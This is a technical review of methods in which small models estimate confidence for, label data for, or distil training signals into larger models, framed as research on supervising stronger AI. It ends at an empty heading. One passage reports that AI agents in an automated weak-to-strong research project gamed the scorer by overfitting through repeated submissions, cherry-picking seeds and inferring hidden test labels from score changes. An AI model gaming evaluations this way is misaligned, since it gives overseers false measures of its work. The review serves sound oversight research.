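In 2023, Shrivastava and colleagues proposed a method that needs no confidence training. GPT-4 answers a multiple-choice question, and Llama 2, whose probabilities are available, answers it separately. The method uses the probability Llama 2 gave its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer, even if the two answers differ.

The experiments covered 12 question-answering datasets. The main measure is the average accuracy as the system answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. With random confidence, this equals GPT-4's ordinary accuracy, 73.5%. Using GPT-4's stated confidence raised it to 80.5%, and using the confidence of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised it to 82.1%. A weighted average of the two models' confidence scores reached 83.4%. A perfect ordering of the answers would score at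 most about 96%, so all these methods achieve less than half of the possible gain.

The AUROC results were similar. AUROC was 0.65 for GPT-4's stated confidence, 0.66 for Llama 2's probabilities and 0.70 for the combination. Llama 2's probabilities helped much more with GPT-3.5, which was about as accurate as Llama 2. They raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71.

Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the transfer to questions that are hard for both models. GPT-4's correctness on each question had a correlation of 0.39 with that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.19 with that of the 13-billion-parameter version. Combining the smaller version's probabilities with GPT-4's stated confidence still gave 66% of the benefit obtained with the larger version.

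Some of that benefit comes from breaking ties. GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions, so its stated confidence can't rank those answers. Giving Llama 2's probabilities a weight of only 0.1% achieved 86% of the gain from the best weighting. But Llama 2's confidence is the same whatever GPT-4 answers, so it can help identify hard questions but can't distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same question.

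### Confidence probes

Much of the recent work uses probes, which are very small classifiers trained on the large model's hidden states. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and adds a constant.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, December 2025) applied linear probes to language models that judge which of two answers is better. The probe reads a middle layer's hidden state at the last token of the judge's output and predicts whether the verdict is right. Training minimises the Brier score on about 23,000 comparisons for which the correct verdict is known.

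In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 8B trained to predict news events. Their probe uses hidden states from layer 21 of 36 and summarises how features vary together across all the tokens in the text. The table gives ECE for this model and for two of the eight judges.

| Large model | Test data | Stated confidence | Probe |
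|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B as judge | Same source as training | 0.131 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B as judge | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B as judge | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Llama 8B trained as judge | Same source as training | 0.213 | 0.069 |
| Llama 8B trained as judge | JudgeBench | 0.263 | 0.135 |
| Llama 8B trained as judge | RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Same source as training | 0.093 | 0.044 |
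| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Sports news | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Al Jazeera news | 0.178 | 0.140 |

The probes are clearly better than the models' stated confidence on familiar data, but their error grows on every new dataset. The forecaster probe's error roughly triples on Al Jazeera news, though the probe is still better than the model's stated confidence. For judges, the advantage can disappear, as it did on RewardBench, where the probes had a higher ECE than stated confidence for all eight judges.

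Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier, so the high confidence that judges habitually state is justified there. For example, a judge that always states 90% is perfectly calibrated when it is right 90% of the time but has an ECE of 0.20 when it is right 70% of the time. The probes learned from harder comparisons and give more cautious estimates, which Radharapu and colleagues consider useful where false confidence is dangerous. But a probe trained on easy comparisons could be overconfident on hard ones, so the caution may come from the training data more than from a reliable property of probes.

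The probes also improved ranking little, even where they improved calibration. On JudgeBench they had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for six of the seven judges compared, but by at most 6 percentage points, and the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. For the forecaster, the AUROC was 0.756 with the probe and 0.758 with stated confidence. The forecaster was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. Adjusting the stated confidence with a curve fitted to the probe's training labels might have removed much of the difference in ECE.

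Sarfati and colleagues compared the probe with other confidence signals on 145 competition mathematics problems unlike the training problems. For the ordinary Qwen3 8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative, the model's adjusted token probabilities. Its AUROC was also higher, at 0.89 against 0.75. For a version of Qwen3 8B trained to state well-calibrated confidence, the probe still had a higher AUROC (0.93 against 0.87), but adjusted stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143). The probe therefore captured information that the other signals lacked, although it was not always the best calibrated.

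### Confidence in one answer or in the model

Sarfati and colleagues found that probes could predict the forecaster's success with an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the forecaster had written any reasoning. The probes had no answer to assess at that point, so they must have been estimating how well the forecaster would do on the question.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes capability calibration from response calibration. Response calibration compares confidence with whether one particular answer is right, while capability calibration compares it with $\mu$, the share of answers that would be right if the model answered the same question many times. The two can differ because models usually choose tokens partly at random.

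For a confidence $s$ based only on the question, the expected squared errors have a simple relationship:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(s - \text{outcome})^2\right]}_{\text{response}} = \underbrace{(s - \mu)^2}_{\text{capability}} + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time. A confidence of 0.6 has no capability error, but its expected response error is 0.24 because each answer is either right or wrong. A checker that assigns 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one has no response error, but its average capability error is 0.24.

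Capability is the quantity to estimate when deciding how many attempts to make. If attempts are independent and each is right with probability $\mu$, the chance that at least one of $k$ is right is $1 - (1-\mu)^k$, or 97% for four attempts at $\mu = 0.6$. A prediction based on a perfect check of a single answer would be either 0% or 100%. On 500 mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues used a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3 8B would succeed within 16 attempts. The mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.125 when they used the correctness of one sampled answer.

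The probe reads only the question and takes less computation than generating one token. It was the best method for Olmo 3 7B on all seven datasets and for Qwen3 8B on five. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, asking the model for its chance of being correct as a percentage, then adjusting that percentage with training labels, was better than the probe on six datasets and tied on the seventh. A model that can estimate its own chances well may not need a probe, although generating the percentage takes more computation.

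The distinction between a question's difficulty and an answer's correctness also applies to the older methods. Llama 2's probabilities, when used as another model's confidence, can only reflect the question's difficulty. APRICOT also takes the answer as input, but its training targets are accuracies for groups of similar questions, so it probably learns a mixture of the two.

### Changing the confidence inside the model

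A probe can also control a change to the large model's hidden states. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced probe-conditioned head intervention. The large model writes its reasoning and answer to a mathematics problem, then writes "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it is confident. Qwen3 4B wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time.

Between the answer and this field is a short, fixed piece of text. While the model processes it, a linear probe at layer 18 estimates the probability $p$ that the model is about to express confidence in a wrong answer. If $p$ is below 0.5, nothing changes. Otherwise the software rescales the outputs of 128 attention heads, the separate units that perform attention within a layer, in layers 19 to 22:

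$$z' = \left(1 + (g - 1)\,p\right) z$$

Here $z$ is a head's output and $g$ is a number learned for that head. With $g = 0.2$ and $p = 0.8$, the head keeps 36% of its usual output. Training adjusts $g$ for each head so that "no" overtakes "yes" after wrong answers, while "yes" keeps at least 70% of its original lead after right answers. A penalty keeps most heads' outputs close to normal.

The table gives results on 5,000 problems, in percent. "Last token" means acting just before the model writes "yes" or "no", and "earlier tokens" means acting on the five tokens before that.

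| Model and position | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no intervention | 21.9 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B, last token | 11.7 | 90.3 | 82.2 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, earlier tokens | 9.2 | 91.1 | 63.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, no intervention | 26.3 | 76.8 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token | 16.9 | 81.7 | 52.5 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, earlier tokens | 23.6 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

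The last two columns cover only answers that originally had a "yes". The paper's abstract reports correcting 82.2% of wrong answers and damaging 5.1% of right ones, but these figures come from different set-ups. The set-up that corrected 82.2%, which acted on the last token, damaged 10.8% of right answers.

As with correctors that rewrite answers, even a low rate of wrongly changing "yes" to "no" matters when most answers are right. Suppose 750 of 1,000 confident answers are right, roughly what Qwen's original ECE implies. Acting on the last token changes "yes" to "no" for about 206 wrong answers and 81 right ones. About 94% of the answers that keep their "yes" are right, up from 75%. Acting on the earlier tokens changes "yes" to "no" for about 158 wrong answers and 38 right ones, and 89% of the remaining confident answers are right.

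Li and colleagues also tried adding an ordinary steering vector at the probe's layer, built from the difference between wrong answers with "yes" and wrong answers with "no". It changed only 0.1% of Qwen's wrong confident answers. They do not report the simplest alternative, replacing "yes" with "no" whenever the probe's estimate $p$ is at least 0.5. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether rescaling the heads adds anything to using the probe alone.

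The results also cover only two small models, mathematics problems and a yes-or-no field, and each model needs its own probe and choice of layers. Gemma's weaker results are consistent with this dependence on the probe, because its hidden states separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones less clearly.

### What this implies for steering

Temperature scaling is much easier than changing what a model writes. Thermometer has to get only one number per task approximately right, and many labelled examples show whether that number is too high or too low. A steering method has to choose a direction among thousands of dimensions, and that choice affects every later word. A small network's success at predicting temperatures is therefore weak evidence that a similar network could correct mistakes in the text.

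Even the head intervention, which alters hidden states, starts only after the answer is complete, so at worst it attaches the wrong confidence to an answer. If the same probe controlled a change during the reasoning, a false alarm could turn a right answer into a wrong one. This is partly why Li and colleagues chose to intervene after the answer.

A confidence estimate can still improve a system's results if the system or its developer uses it to decide which outputs to use. In the earlier example with two levels of confidence, a system that answers everything is right 70% of the time. If it gives users only the 60 answers at 90% confidence and sends the other 40 to a person, 90% of the answers it gives are right. A developer could similarly remove doubtful labels before training another model on them. Both uses depend on how well the estimator ranks answers by their chance of being right,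 which a single temperature barely affects, and on whether it stays accurate on new questions.

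## Training a large model on a small model's labels

A confidence estimate leaves the large model unchanged. A small model has a more lasting effect when it labels the large model's training data, because the large model keeps what it learns and can then run without the small one. However, the large model may also learn the small model's mistakes.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI designed the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of a human supervisor. The experiment has three steps.

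1. Fine-tune a small model on half of a labelled dataset, then have it label the other half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{large model trained on true labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

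If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the model trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. Step 3 uses true labels only for comparison, because nobody would have them in the situation the experiment imitates.

Burns and colleagues used untuned models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining computation differed by a factor of up to ten million. They tested three types of task: 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best next move, and reward modelling, in which it had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred.

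| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some closely matched pairs | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies themselves |

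Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the results were weakest in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants to behave well. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without further work, training on human preferences would probably scale poorly to models that surpass human ability.

In chess, larger students recovered less of the performance gap for a given supervisor. Adding two intermediate models helped. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on. The same approach improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the replies, regardless of which one people preferred, raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the comparison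 model had the same extra training.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding that peak requires true labels.

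More recent work has come closer to closing the gap in reward modelling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that a method called ANCHOR matched training on true labels (0.11 points better on average) when the training and test data came from the same source. On preference data from other sources, ANCHOR scored 5.45 points lower than a model trained on true labels from the source being tested. Weak labels may not explain all of that difference, because a model trained on true labels from the original source would also lose some accuracy on other sources.

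### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues got their largest improvement on language tasks by training the student partly on its own opinions. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\left(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}_t(x)\right)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when its first argument, the student's probability, matches its second, the target. The term $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ rises over the first fifth of training from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

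Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which a threshold of 0.5 rounds up to 1. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its answer. The formula works the same way when the student is wrong, so it can help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor.

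With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. (The paper's introduction reports a PGR of about half for plain training of GPT-4 on a GPT-2-level model's labels.) The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases its answers agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. The threshold is also hard to apply outside simple classification. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which requires knowing that half of the true answers are yes.

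### How the experiment differs from people supervising AI

Burns and colleagues say their experiment may be too optimistic in two ways, one of which concerns imitation. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from human writing. When trained on human labels, such a model could imitate the people who wrote them, including their errors. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small language models, and the larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often. Imitation may therefore be a smaller problem in the experiment than with human supervisors.

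The other difference is that the students had probably already seen good answers to many of the questions, because their pretraining text contained much human discussion of similar ones. If a future model is better than people at some task, its training text may contain no examples of that level of performance, which could make its ability harder to bring out with labels.

Burns and colleagues tested this second concern with images. They used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures for training a linear probe on the features of DINO, a vision model pretrained without any labels. The probe reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels, for a PGR of 42%. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen correct labels in pretraining. However, people recognise everyday objects well, so the test does not cover superhuman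 abilities.

### Keeping only the labels that seem right

If wrong labels cause the harm, another option is to remove them before training. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi had more success in *Trust Functions* (June 2026) by using the supervisor's internal state. They trained a small network, much like the confidence probes described earlier, to read the supervisor's last hidden state at the end of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. It learns to reproduce those answers for multiple-choice questions and chess. For mathematics, it trains by reinforcement learning, with the supervisor's answers in place of the true ones.

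The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the pairs. "Unfiltered" means weak labels chosen without regard to trust. The students trained on true labels had the same number of examples.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student untrained | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
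| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Gemma 3 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On general knowledge, five of eight students did as well with trusted labels as with true ones, within statistical error. One did better and two did worse. Filtering added little on competition mathematics, where unfiltered labels already gave most of the possible improvement even though the supervisor rarely solved such problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues note that earlier research had improved Qwen models at mathematics using rewards unrelated to correctness. The Llama result is therefore better evidence. Unfiltered labels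 lowered that model's accuracy by 2.8 points, and trusted labels raised it by 5.3.

In chess, four of the five Qwen students did better with trusted labels than with true ones, but the two larger OLMo2 students did more than 11 points worse. The Qwen gain came mostly from the choice of puzzles, because the students with true labels had trained on random ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles chosen for the 14-billion-parameter student but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, accuracy was 43.6%, almost the same as with the supervisor's moves.

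Uzunoğlu and colleagues also repeated the process, with each trained Qwen student supervising the next larger one. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 48.2% this way, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. Each stage needed a new trust network trained on labelled puzzles.

### What the trust network needs

The trust network must be trained on questions with known answers, though these can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, and applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. On chess puzzles, the network's AUROC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

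The network does not transfer to a new task format. When applied to multiple-choice questions, a network trained on chess had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance, compared with 0.92 for one trained on MMLU. To train the network, a developer would therefore need correct answers to questions of roughly the same form as those the supervisor is labelling.

For general knowledge and mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used true labels from the new task to decide how many examples to keep, though not which ones. They suggest setting the number from a small labelled sample instead.

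The transfer between question sets may be less impressive than it appears, because some of the questions probably overlap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues name MMLU's training split as their source. The only training split in TensorFlow's *hendrycks test* is a set of 99,842 auxiliary questions, which matches the number in the experiment. According to GitCode's *cais mmlu*, a copy of the benchmark's description, these questions come from ARC and OpenBookQA, among other datasets. ARC (in two parts) and OpenBookQA make up three of the five sets that the network then filtered. Its AUROC was between 0.996 and 1.000 on those three sets, but only 0.69 to 0.85 on the other two, SciQ and Social IQa. The overlap is an inference, but near-perfect scores on exactly those three sets are hard to explain otherwise.

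Filtering still helped on SciQ and Social IQa, where there is no apparent overlap. Averaged over all eight students, trusted labels beat unfiltered ones by 1.3 points on those two sets and by 3.2 points on the other three. The 1.3-point gain is probably a better guide to how much the method would help on new questions.

### Where to start measuring the gap

The OLMo2 13B result on general knowledge shows how much PGR depends on the baseline. Burns and colleagues use the supervisor's score as the baseline, whereas Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student's score.

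| OLMo2 13B student | Accuracy | Share of gap, from supervisor (43.1) | Share of gap, from untrained student (73.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.8 | 81% | 0% |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 74.7 | 83% | 12% |
| Trusted weak labels | 80.9 | 99% | 96% |
| True labels | 81.2 | 100% | 100% |

Training on unfiltered labels improved the student's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The trained student recovers 83% of the gap when the gap is measured from the supervisor's accuracy, but the untrained student would already score 81% on that measure.

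The supervisor-based measure can be positive when training makes the student worse. On OpenBookQA alone, the supervisor scored 33.4% and the same student scored 65.4% before training. Training on unfiltered weak labels lowered the student's score to 54.2%, while training on true labels raised it to 80.0%. The PGR measured from the supervisor's score is 45%, although training on the weak labels lowered the student's score by 11 points.

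Measuring from the untrained student's score can mislead in the opposite direction. In chess, the untrained models score zero because they rarely write a valid move in the required format, so learning the format counts as progress. For OLMo2 13B, unfiltered labels recover 70% of the gap when it is measured from the untrained student, but 38% when it is measured from the supervisor, which had already learned the format. A cautious evaluation would measure from whichever of these two models scores higher.

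In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that some large models trained on chess labels from much weaker models did worse than the same large models without that training, even though their performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually positive. On many language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. Some of the gap that weak labels recovered may therefore reflect abilities that a good prompt would also have brought out.

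### Letting the student choose when to use weak labels

A trust network judges the supervisor's answers. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first released in November 2025, instead had the student judge itself. They trained it to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions:

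$$l_{\text{new}} = 0.9\, l_{\text{weak}} + 0.1 \sum_j a_j\, l_j$$

Here $l_j$ is the label of another question in the batch, and $a_j$ is larger when that question's hidden state is closer to the current question's. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the weighted average over the batch is 0.9, the new label is 0.36.

The student was Qwen 14B, a model from 2023. It learned to estimate P(IK) from ARC science questions with true answers. The table gives percent accuracy on three datasets converted into yes-or-no questions.

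| Supervisor, dataset | Supervisor | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

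The selective method did best in all six cases, while one student trained with the confidence loss did worse than its supervisor. But the selective method recovered only 15 to 71% of the gap, measured from the supervisor's performance, and the comparison does not include the untrained student.

Some of the advantage probably comes from the true ARC answers rather than from choosing labels well. Lang and colleagues also trained a student that learned to estimate P(IK) in the same way but always used the weak labels. With the Qwen supervisor, this student scored 90.0%, 82.6% and 82.3% on the three datasets, achieving between about a third and three quarters of the selective method's improvement over plain training.

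The student's estimates of whether it would answer correctly also transferred unevenly across datasets. After training on ARC, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on the two reading datasets, but only 0.64 on the harder Winogrande questions and 0.48, no better than chance, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Training the estimator on GSM8K itself raised the AUROC there to 0.69.

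### Methods found by automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported using AI agents to search for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, and some of the test data came from sources not used in training. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, and their best method reached 0.97. The agents' work took about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000.

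The two figures reflect unequal effort, since the agents worked for far longer and could invent methods as well as tune them. The agents never saw the test labels directly, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them choose whatever worked best on the test data. Some also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, or changed one prediction at a time and inferred the true label from the change in score. Anthropic, where the project took place, says it detected and disqualified entries that involved cheating.

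Applying the methods to new tasks is a better test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, with new tuning but no other changes, reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging computer code. Another of the agents' top methods reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results on code. This second method relied on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

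Wen and colleagues give the steps of five methods, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93, but not of the one that scored 0.97. One of the five, which scored 0.78, estimates which of the supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them.

1. The untrained large model compares replies A and B under several prompt wordings and in both orders. Its preferences give an initial probability that A is better.
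2. For each pair, the software records the supervisor's confidence, the strength of the large model's preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. From these features, it estimates how often the supervisor errs on pairs like this one. It needs no true labels, because it looks for the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
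4. It combines the initial probability with the supervisor's label $w$, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{A better} \mid w) = \frac{P(w \mid \text{A better})\, P(\text{A better})}{P(w \mid \text{A better})\, P(\text{A better}) + P(w \mid \text{B better})\, P(\text{B better})}$$

5. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. The software then uses the student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's error rates again, corrects the labels again, and repeats the cycle once more.

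Suppose the large model initially gives A a probability of 0.8 but the supervisor chooses B. On pairs like this, the supervisor chooses B an estimated 30% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The corrected probability for A is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or 0.67, so the method chooses A despite the supervisor's label. If the supervisor were more reliable, with rates of 5% and 95%, A's probability would fall to 0.17 and the method would choose B.

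The method that scored 0.93 relies even less on the small model. It looks for a direction in the large model's hidden states that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. The weak labels determine which end of that direction means "better" and help determine how much each example counts in a first round of training. The method then adjusts the student's adapter without labels, rewarding confident predictions that do not depend on the order of the replies. Much of the high score therefore seems to come from organising information already in the large model.

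Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. Its best configuration improved accuracy on a set of helpfulness preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues think the untrained model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. In the worked example, if the large model's initial probability for A is 0.52 instead of 0.8 and the supervisor's error rates are unchanged, the corrected probability for A is only 0.35, so the supervisor's choice of B stands. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew because they only asked it to pick A or B with a single token. They did not try letting it reason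 first. The trial also does not show how the 0.97 method would have performed at that scale.

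## Training on what changed in a small model, or on data it selects

When a small model labels data for a large one, the large model also trains on the small model's labelling errors. Two other methods don't require the small model to label anything. The large model can learn from what reinforcement learning changed in the small one, or the small one can help select the large model's training examples.

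### Using the policy shift as a reward

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, start with two copies of a small model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Distillation means training one model on another's token probabilities, and "on-policy" means that the model in training writes the text itself. The large model answers mathematics problems, and both small copies score every token it writes. Each token's reward is the small model's policy shift. Nobody has to check whether the large model's answers are right. The objective includes the usual penalty for drifting from the large model's starting point $\pi_0$:

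$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi^{S}_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{S}_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

By the same log-ratio identity that justifies score offsets, the shift can stand in for the reward that trained the small model. The ideal result is

$$\pi_{\star}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi^{S}_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{S}_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

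With $\beta = 1$, emulated fine-tuning targets this distribution too, but Direct On-Policy Distillation trains the offset into the large model's weights.

In practice, training treats the shift on each token as that token's whole reward and ignores its effect on later tokens. It also considers only the $k$ tokens that the large model finds most likely at each position. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, written $\bar{p}_t(v)$, and follows the gradient

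$$\sum_t \sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \bar{p}_t(v)\, r_t(v)\, \nabla \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $r_t(v)$ is the shift for token $v$. Suppose the large model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and reinforcement learning doubled the small model's probability for the first and cut the other two by a quarter. The rewards are 0.69, −0.29 and −0.29. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities should end up at 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, and with $\beta = 2$ at 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. Without a penalty, the first token would take all the probability. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) points out that this happens with any such reward that leaves out the large model's own probabilities.

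No single $\beta$ suits every pair of models. The size of the shift depends on how strongly the small model's own training penalised drift, and the two copies don't reveal that. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty at every step $m$:

$$\beta_{m+1} = \text{clip}\left(\beta_m \left(1 + 0.01\, \text{sgn}(\bar{r}_m)\right),\; 0.5,\; 2.5\right)$$

Here $\bar{r}_m$ is the average reward in the batch, weighted by the large model's probabilities, and "clip" keeps the result between 0.5 and 2.5. A positive average raises the penalty by 1%, which discourages the large model from exaggerating the shift. A negative average lowers it by 1%, which lets the large model move away from tokens that reinforcement learning made less likely.

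### Why imitation hurt and the shift helped

The main test used R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, and JustRL-1.5B, a version of it further trained with reinforcement learning. That training had raised the small model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 28.5% to 51.3%. The larger R1-Distill-7B scored 56.7%. Training it to imitate JustRL-1.5B lowered its score to about 50%, but training it on the shift between the two small models raised its score to 63.1%.

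*Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) gives an exact decomposition that helps explain the difference. When a model $\pi$ imitates a teacher, its training signal for each token is

$$\log \frac{\pi^{S}_{\text{after}}}{\pi} = \log \frac{\pi^{S}_{\text{after}}}{\pi^{S}_{\text{before}}} + \log \frac{\pi^{S}_{\text{before}}}{\pi}$$

The first term on the right is the shift, and the second pulls the student towards the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for a useful token from 0.1 to 0.2, and the large model already gives it 0.6. The shift is +0.69 and the pull is −1.79. They sum to −1.10, so imitation makes the token less likely.

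The table gives accuracy in percent for the three large models that Feng and colleagues trained on this shift.

| Model | AIME 2024: before | after | AIME 2025: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

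All three improved on both tests, which is good evidence that the method works beyond a single model. But each year's competition has only 30 problems, so the 6.4-point gain for R1-Distill-7B amounts to about two problems. Qwen3-1.7B is barely larger than its teacher and started with slightly lower scores, so its improvement provides little evidence about weak supervisors. A second small pair, trained with different data, also helped Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-7B, but the teacher in that pair was stronger than both.

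### Is it better than reinforcement learning on the large model?

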